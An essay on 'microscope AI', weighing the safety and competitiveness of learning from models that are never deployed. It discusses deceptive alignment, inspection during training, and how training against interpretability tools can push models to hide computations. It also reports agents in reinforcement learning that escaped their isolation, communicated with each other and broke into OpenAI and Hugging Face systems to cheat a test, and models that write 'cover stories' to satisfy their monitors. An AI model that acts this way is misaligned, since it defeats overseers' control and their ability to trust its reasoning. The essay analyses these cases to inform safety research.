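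Wyeth was sceptical and now takes the argument more seriously, but he still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" For it to be malign in practice, the other universe would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, and provide enough computing power for huge numbers of simulations. Its inhabitants would have to care a lot about other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who had the same idea. Hypotheses involving them also lose weight each time an important moment passes and nothing strange happens.

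No computer can carry out the calculation that the ideal predictor requires. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the simulated agents can't run the predictor either, or simulate anyone who does, at least in a strict sense. Hubinger thinks approximations with limited computing time could be completely safe. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each prediction, too little to simulate the history of a universe.

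Commenters on Wyeth's post disagree about whether such limits solve the whole problem. One proposes considering only programs below a certain length and running time, which preserves the guarantee about total error. Another replies that the limits would exclude our own universe, because simulating it takes far too long. The search would instead find some efficient general method of prediction, which might have goals of its own and could wait for the right moment to make a false prediction. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because giving a crucial event a one-in-a-million chance just before it happens adds only about 20 bits to the total error, which can easily fit within a limit of hundreds. So for real models, the worry shifts from other universes to learned optimisers.

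### Deception that forms before the tools can find it

A learned optimiser might work out that it is in training. If it wants to keep its goal, its best plan may be to behave as its developers wish and pursue the goal later. This is called deceptive alignment. Such a model behaves as well as an honest one during training, so scores can't distinguish them. Which kind training produces therefore depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to settle on one solution when several fit equally well. *How likely are malign priors over objectives*, an unfinished post about the arguments for expecting deceptive models, says that nobody understands these biases well.

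The audit in Hubinger's first step fails if a model becomes deceptive before the tools can detect its optimisation, and the model might then also start to hide what it is doing. Hubinger thinks that inspecting a model after training probably wouldn't catch deception, because the tools would have to work on a model that was trying to trick them. He prefers to inspect the model during training, often enough to catch deception as soon as it appears. He also suggests checking for a simpler property that rules deception out, such as myopia, which means that the model chooses its outputs by a fixed standard, like accuracy, instead of by their consequences. A myopic model would also meet Byrnes's condition for a safe microscope.

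If an inspection does find a problem, the developers can start again, which Olah compared to a mulligan, a golfer's free second shot. How much this helps depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose a fraction q of training runs produce a deceptive model, the tools miss a deceptive model with probability m, and they never raise a false alarm. If the developers restart until a model passes, the chance that this model is deceptive is

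qm / (qm + 1 − q)

If inspection tools miss one deceptive model in ten, a model that passes inspection has a 9% chance of being deceptive when half of all training runs produce deceptive models, and a 47% chance when nine in ten do. Good tools therefore can't make up for a training method that usually produces deceptive models.

Christiano is more hopeful about detection in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, his response to Olah's call for proposals. He thinks models might eventually hide their thinking even if training doesn't push them to, but that hiding it may be extremely hard and careful observers would probably see this behavior develop. He also thinks people could learn a lot from weaker models that can't hide anything. The modular addition study only partly supports him, because Nanda's team needed the finished network to trace how its method had formed, and an auditor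 watching for the first signs of deception may have no finished example.

There are reports of something similar in current models. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the systems that monitor it. This is weak evidence about models trained only to predict, because it concerns the reasoning that models write out, not their activations, and because reinforcement learning is a main part of how the companies train their most advanced models.

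A deceptive model that is never deployed would have no opportunity to act unless one arose during training, through the people who study what it has learned, or under a later owner.

### Training that lets a model act

Training on fixed data gives a model almost no opportunity to act. The model receives existing text, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and is scored on the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Its predictions don't affect what text it sees.

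A model trained by reinforcement learning with tools already acts during training, often on a computer connected to others. A developer sets a task such as repairing a program. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result and writes another, sometimes for hours. A grader then scores the outcome, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely.

A model trained by reinforcement learning also has to act many times to learn a small amount. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that predicting text gives a model one token's worth of information for every token it produces. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one token can carry up to log₂ 50,000, or nearly 16 bits. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands or millions of tokens before it receives a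 single bit. Each attempt also gives the model a chance to discover that cheating earns a good score.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs that began in May and June 2026 for several research models that OpenAI didn't plan to release. Some of the agents got around the restrictions meant to isolate them, communicated with one another and reached the internet. In July, during tests of hacking ability, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. A model that OpenAI kept for internal research did most of this.

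The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe the surrounding systems had become more common, and training had then reinforced them.

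Customers would probably have been safer with this model than OpenAI's own researchers were. The company later found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to break into systems in this test. OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning didn't cover the July tests, and the company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An internal team had already noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

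OpenAI's first repairs did not prevent another escape, and the company paused training again in September (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar attacks by their models. But many of the models in these incidents had their usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*.

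These incidents show that a model can do harm without being released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The incidents are much weaker evidence about pure predictors. OpenAI's agents had tools and difficult tasks, and training had rewarded them for finishing such tasks, while a model trained only on fixed data takes no actions that training could reinforce. It can still become an agent if developers connect it to tools, which they might do just to test how capable it is.

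Learning by acting can also be harmless if the actions can't affect anything outside the training environment. In training, for example, AlphaZero could only move pieces on a simulated board. The companies' strongest language models lack this protection because they act on real computers during much of their training. Scientists who want to learn from the internals of such models are relying on a training process that was risky.

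### Weights that somebody can steal or release

A trained model's parameters, or weights, are a file of numbers. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, even if the developer has promised not to deploy it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people who hold a model's weights can remove its safety constraints. A pure predictor may have none to remove, since developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in later training. A thief could also connect the predictor to tools and train it as an agent, without paying to build the predictor.

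Microscope AI makes it somewhat harder to keep a model's weights secret, because many specialists may need to study the same model. They can work through an interface that shows activations without letting them copy the weights, but someone has to build and guard it. The danger may also come from inside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached the company's research systems, and the company has since further restricted access to weights and locked away the weights of the model that did most of the damage.

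The developer might also change its mind about deployment, especially under commercial pressure. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The second model may have met the criteria, but holding back the first didn't commit OpenAI to holding back the next. Microscope AI in the strong sense would require a promise kept for years, even when management changes.

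Mills reports that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies. If those models wrote code and ran experiments, they would still be deployed, so this would not be microscope AI. Internal models may also get less scrutiny. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its process for assessing catastrophic risks to externally deployed models, but only "in some cases" to internal ones.

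Deleting the weights after the study would prevent theft and later release, but researchers could no longer recheck a doubtful feature or test a new idea on the same model. That is a serious loss while the tools are still improving. Whether or not the weights are deleted, keeping one model secret may not help for long. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

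### Knowledge that spreads

People can misuse what they learn from a model even if the model is never deployed. In the antibiotics study, Wong and colleagues trained networks to predict which compounds harm human cells so that they could avoid them, but someone else might use such predictions to find harmful compounds. When Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it could ban their accounts because Claude runs on systems the company oversees, CBS News explains. Once a formula is published, nobody can cut off its readers in this way.

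Before publication, extracted knowledge is easier to control than a deployed model, which will attempt almost any question. Each finding answers only one question, so reviewers can judge findings separately and withhold the dangerous ones. This protects people only if the researchers agree to the review and can recognise the danger.

Knowledge from inside a model can also speed up AI development. When Sandmann's team found that Leela was overriding its own winning moves, they adjusted its activations and it solved more puzzles. Hubinger thought that microscope AI might give people the knowledge to build other systems safely, but he also warned that STEM AI could produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to do what people want. Findings from a microscope could do the same if they mostly concern how to make networks more capable. The same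 research might also reveal faults that nobody had noticed, as it did in Leela, so the overall effect depends heavily on which findings researchers look for and who receives them.

### When a model only looks readable

People who trust a wrong interpretation of a model may be worse off than people who know they can't interpret it. Ordinary mistakes, such as the misleading labels given to directions in BERT, can affect any use of interpretability. Developers can make the problem much worse by training a model to look good under interpretability tools. Christiano warns in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* that if developers train models not to appear to think certain kinds of thoughts, gradient descent will find a way to hide those thoughts.

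To see why, suppose that an interpretability tool raises an alarm when it detects a forbidden computation, and that developers add the alarm to what training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · alarm

Suppose the computation reduces the prediction loss by 0.10 and the tool's alarm adds 0.30 to the total loss. Dropping the computation would lower the total by 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the network could instead carry out the same computation in a form the tool can't read, and this raised the prediction loss by only 0.02, the total would fall by 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. Training would then favour hiding the computation over dropping it, even if the model had no intention to deceive.

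Training for readability doesn't always create this pressure. Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections in their sparse transformers, and Cranmer's team limited the length of the messages in their graph networks. These limits apply to everything the network computes, not to particular thoughts, so hiding one thought brings no special benefit. Hubinger's instruction to stop when the tools reveal optimisation creates a milder form of pressure. But if developers adjust the training and try again until the tools no longer reveal optimisation, they may select for a model that the tools can't read.

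A learned optimiser might also deliberately mislead the people inspecting it. Byrnes once half-joked about training a model in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and digging out the computer to inspect it. He thought an ambitious misaligned system could still have left manipulative traps on the hard drive. To do that, the model would have to predict how people would inspect it. A language model might learn a good deal about interpretability tools from its training text, but training on fixed data never rewards it for using that knowledge to influence the people inspecting it.

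People will probably need a language model to help describe what they find in large networks, as Simon and Zou did with their protein features. This assistant is another source of danger because it is itself deployed, and it could misreport what a predictor contains even if the predictor is harmless.

An experiment can expose a false scientific claim, whatever caused the error. An audit of a model has no equivalent test, because it concerns what the model would do in situations that haven't happened yet. Developers can keep some interpretability tools out of training and use them only for inspection, so that training can't adapt to them. Christiano thinks interpretability is very useful even if it can't withstand the pressure of training, because it can still give an early warning.

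### Who would have to keep an undeployed model safe?

An undeployed model is safer than a deployed one if the people around it meet conditions like these:

| Condition | Who would have to keep it |
|---|---|
| Training uses only fixed data, or actions that can't reach anything outside | The researchers who design the training, and security staff |
| Tests give the model no tools, or have at least the safeguards that customers get | The team that runs the tests |
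| Inspections take place throughout training, and a bad result stops it | Inspectors whose jobs don't depend on finishing the model |
| Training never rewards the model for passing the inspections | The researchers who design the training |
| Few people can copy the weights, and nobody can deploy the model without outside approval | The company, its future owners and a regulator |
| Somebody reviews dangerous findings before publication | The scientists and an independent reviewer |

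Most of these depend on the developer, and OpenAI's experience shows how that can fail without anyone intending it. The leaders who handled the first security problem in July didn't realise how significant an internal team's observations in May had been. The company has since written clearer rules about who can stop a training run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

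Outsiders can help, but only if they have access. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times.

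Governments could make some of the conditions compulsory. Exame reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them, but his call does not commit the companies to anything. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Such rules could cover a model that never leaves the laboratory, which rules that apply only at release would miss.

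## Can people who learn from models keep pace with AI systems that act?

A developer that keeps a powerful model safely undeployed still has rivals who deploy theirs. Hubinger treats this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Building nothing is perfectly safe, but it doesn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous, so a safe proposal also has to be one that people would want to use. He divides this requirement into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a developer with a reasonable lead could build a system this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

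### The cost of finding out what a model knows

Microscope AI easily passes the first part of the training test. Developers of today's language agents first train a model to predict text and then teach it to act, so a team that wants only the predictor can skip the later stages, though its model will lack whatever it would have learned in them.

Most of the effort goes into getting the knowledge out of the model. In 2020 Hubinger thought it was unclear whether this could be competitive, and that it would depend on the tools. The tools have improved a lot since then, but using them still takes a great deal of skilled time or computing power. Anthropic's researchers needed hours to read the graph for one short prompt, and the readable sparse networks that Gao's team trained needed at least a hundred times the usual computing power. There are also few people to do the work. Goodfire's *On Optimism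 for Interpretability* gives a rough guess of fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers worldwide in 2025.

Models don't stay at the frontier for long. Anthropic released three leading models between September 2025 and February 2026, so a team that spent a year studying the first would have finished well after the third came out. This matters more to a developer that has to audit each new model from the beginning than to a biologist, since a fact about proteins remains true when a better model appears.

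### How many decisions, and how fast?

Hubinger thinks whether microscope AI passes the performance test depends on the job. If people mainly want AI for a small number of important decisions, like a chief executive's, then keeping a person in charge adds little expense, and giving that person better knowledge may be enough. Some customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, who may find it easier to negotiate and work with other people. Microscope AI doesn't help with large numbers of small decisions that are each worth too little to justify hiring anyone, or with work that needs fine motor control. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he adds the example of running a factory, where a system may have to respond faster than any person can.

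People can handle many small decisions a little better than this suggests, because they can reuse a finding. Goodfire's researchers turned what they learned from the Alzheimer's model into a simple classifier with eleven measures, which a laboratory could run on any number of blood samples without the original model. But much of what a model has learned can be lost when people turn it into something they can reuse. The two facial features that Ludwig and Mullainathan named covered perhaps a fifth of what their network had found in the mug shots.

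The case of a few large decisions is a little worse, because a well-informed person may still decide less well than the model would. After their lessons, the four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 24 of 51 puzzles. The researchers had picked unusually hard positions, but a player who studied AlphaZero would still often choose a different move. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the human role changed in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, decided more and more games, and by then the person was making the team worse.

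Hubinger also counted AI research among the big-picture jobs that microscope AI might handle. That now looks half right. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic says people are still needed mainly for "research taste", the judgement to decide which problems are worth solving. That is a big-picture job, but AI research also involves a huge amount of coding and experimenting, which agents increasingly do. And if a model is worse than people at choosing problems, people probably can't learn much about that skill from its internals.

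### When understanding is the slowest step

Suppose that a project takes ten months, and people spend two of them understanding what a model has found. If AI makes the other eight months of work ten times faster, the project takes 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 months, which is 3.6 times faster than before. If the other work took no time at all, the project would still take two months, so it could never be more than five times faster. In general, if understanding takes a share h of the time and everything else becomes s times faster,

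speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The limit is 1/h, however large s becomes.

| Share of the project spent on understanding | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One fifth | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| One twentieth | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| One hundredth | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Gwern applies the first row to high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the programs can at most double the firm's trading speed, and the firm will lose to one without an overseer.

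A claim from software shows how much slower AI-assisted work can become when people must first understand the result. According to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that a developer using it had rewritten Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in another programming language in six days. He estimated that a human team would have needed about a year, which implies a speed-up of around sixtyfold. If somebody had then spent two months understanding the new code before anyone used it, the speed-up would have been between five and six times.

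The same arithmetic can also favour microscope AI. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with one year spent studying a model and nine on laboratory work and clinical trials that no software can shorten. A rival whose agents skip the year of study still needs nine years. The time people take to understand a model is a serious handicap in fields such as software, where everything else can become fast, but a small one where progress depends on how quickly cells grow or patients respond.

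### What happens when people can't keep up

In AI research, the rest of the work has become much faster, at least by the developers' own figures. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges (Nolan, 2026) and "leads" 26% of its research and development (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves, even if nobody understands the result.

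Anthropic also reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though more code isn't the same as more research. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

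The best independent evidence comes from an ordinary software company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double code changes per engineer. The company reached the target ten months later, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2. Some of that rise may have had other causes, and the researchers' cautious estimate of the gain from AI is 46%.

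The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human review also became less thorough. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

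So Amdahl's law didn't hold the company back, because people stopped doing much of the slow step. The researchers saw no obvious harm, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. These coarse measures can miss defects, and they don't measure how much the staff still know about their own software, which developers learn about partly by reviewing code.

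Other companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code, and the company now has Claude review every proposed change.

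A software company can skip reading the code an AI writes because its customers want a program that works. People using microscope AI have to do the reading, because its product is human understanding. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI's work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. If they are right, microscope AI will be limited in the near future mainly by people's time, and less by concepts they can't understand.

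### Can a model that never acts know enough?

How fast people can learn from a model doesn't matter if inspecting it reveals little. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that microscope AI goes against almost every economic incentive and that interpretability has taught people almost nothing about the world. He doubts that anyone could learn category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, by reverse engineering mathematician Terence Tao's brain. He notes that Go players learn from what programs do, as Filan had observed, and that the 2022 study of AlphaZero found only chess concepts people already had.

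Segerie also argues, in what he calls "fuzzy reasoning", that microscope AI is self-contradictory. A new fact could come from one of three places. If somebody has already written it down, a search engine is enough. If it isn't in the data at all, someone has to experiment or actively think to find it, and a system that does so is an agent. If it is a deep pattern in the data that nobody has noticed, a model might learn it just by predicting, but people would struggle to extract it from the model. He also suspects that learning such patterns without exploration takes more ability than learning them with it. Even legendary mathematicians don't just read textbooks, so a model that could learn them without exploring might already be too dangerous.

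His summary of what people had learned was fair in August 2023, though it left out the knot theorem. The grandmaster study came out later that year, and the findings about antibiotics and judges followed. The knot project also counts against his suspicion about dangerous ability, because a network with three small layers found a relation that specialists had missed, and nobody would call that network superhuman in general. His argument is stronger against a single general model meant to replace agents everywhere.

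He is partly right about experiments, since the single-cell models that learned only from undisturbed cells did badly. But the model doesn't have to run the experiments itself. The linear model that did better had learned from experiments that biologists ran. This keeps the model passive but limits discovery to the speed at which people can run experiments.

Gwern argues that agents will win commercially because customers want things done, and businesses that can do them without human involvement will outcompete those that can't. He also argues that agents should become more intelligent than passive systems, because choosing their own data, experiments and computations helps them learn.

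Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Segerie's whole approach in a comment on Segerie's post. He wrote that major breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. This is a good reason to keep funding interpretability, but it doesn't give a developer much reason to give up agents now, since almost any research could open up such possibilities.

### Where somebody has to understand first

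Some work can't go ahead until a person understands it. Bodkin and colleagues mention rules that require qualified people to run nuclear plants, manufacture medicines and take responsibility for financial statements. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. These rules also slow down agents, which narrows the agents' advantage. But they mostly require people to understand a plant, a process or an AI system's limits, so a hospital could comply with the AI Act and still use a deployed model without learning what the model knows about disease.

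Companies may also pay for insight directly. Goodfire expects extracting knowledge from superhuman models to become one of the main ways of doing science. Its example is the DNA model Evo 2, whose activations reveal where a species belongs on the tree of life. Biologists already had that tree, so the example shows that the method can recover real structure but not that it can find anything new. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in this forecast.

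Selling insight still makes sense as a business because a company doesn't have to beat agents at office work or coding. It needs one field where a model predicts better than the experts and a single finding, such as a drug target or a blood test, is worth a lot. Similarly, Hubinger thinks solving a few scientific problems with STEM AI could be worth more than everything else advanced AI might do.

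None of this requires microscope AI in the strong sense. Goodfire's customers can still deploy the models it helps them study, and Goodfire also wants to use its tools to debug and improve deployed models. Customers who pay for insight can fund the research technique while agents spread everywhere else.

### Letting AI do the reading

The most direct way to relieve the bottleneck is to have AI interpret the models. Researchers already use language models to label features, and Goodfire says its agents for interpretability research are producing promising results. If agents cut the two months of understanding in the ten-month project to half a month, the greatest possible speed-up would rise from fivefold to twentyfold.

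If agents do the interpretability research, microscope AI needs deployed agents again. Such an agent runs experiments on a computer, decides what to look at next and writes a report that people will act on, so it has many of the abilities that the proposal was meant to keep out of use. People also see the studied model only through the agent's account. The agent can leave out things they would want to know, and nobody will notice unless they check some of its work by hand, which takes up the time it was supposed to save.

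Bodkin and colleagues describe something similar at OpenAI. They quote a researcher there, known online as roon, who says that after one copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, writes code, staff have "no choice" but to ask another copy to use it. By roon's account, people were still reading the code one or two model generations earlier.

Developers could make this safer by using a weaker, well-tested model as the reader and leaving the strongest one undeployed. That would preserve part of Hubinger's protection, because the most capable system would still take no actions. It would work only if the weaker model can find what matters inside the stronger one, which is least certain for knowledge the weaker model doesn't have. Segerie opposes automating the work for another reason. He fears that a readable version of a powerful model would make it much easier to improve AI, perhaps enough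 for AI systems to improve themselves.

### How long would a lead last?

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah thought a coalition of developers with a strong lead might be able to keep using microscope AI instead of agents long enough to make agents safe.

How much time it would have depends on how far the microscopes slow it down. Suppose it is L months ahead and advances at a fraction f of its rivals' speed. Its lead runs out after

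L / (1 − f) months

A coalition with a twelve-month lead that moves at half its rivals' speed stays ahead for two years. At a fifth of their speed, it stays ahead for fifteen months, only three more than if it had stopped altogether. To stay ahead for long, it would need a very large lead or microscope AI nearly as productive as agents.

The formula assumes that the rivals' speed stays constant, but their agents may help them build better agents. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that this feedback isn't yet strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. If it becomes strong enough, a lead that looks like two years could disappear much sooner. The lead may be less than a year to begin with, since OpenAI expects other developers to catch up with its models soon.

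A general slowdown could replace a lead. If a rule halved the speed of everyone building agents, a coalition already moving at half their speed would keep up. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow down or briefly stop work on the most advanced models, according to Scientific American. Nolan described this as urging an industry-wide pause, but Anthropic argued only for having the option, which doesn't mean that anyone has agreed to pause.

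More detailed proposals followed. Bodkin and colleagues describe one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that would tie the pace of development to checkpoints for what models can do. Another, by Lifland and others, would limit the computing power that developers spend on making AI more capable and make them wait before using a new model for AI research. The waiting period comes closest to what Olah had in mind, because for a while a developer could inspect a powerful model but not use it to build the next one. The developer might not use that time to study the model, though. OpenAI paused training in September to contain its agents, not to learn from them.

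A rule could also require every developer to maintain human understanding of its work, so that no one gains by skipping it. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on that piece stops, as does any release that depends on it, until they can. According to the proposal, no published assurance scheme for frontier AI requires this. Researchers would need to know a project's design, code and process thoroughly, but they would need only the industry's usual knowledge of the model's internals and would not have to explain why the model behaves as it does.
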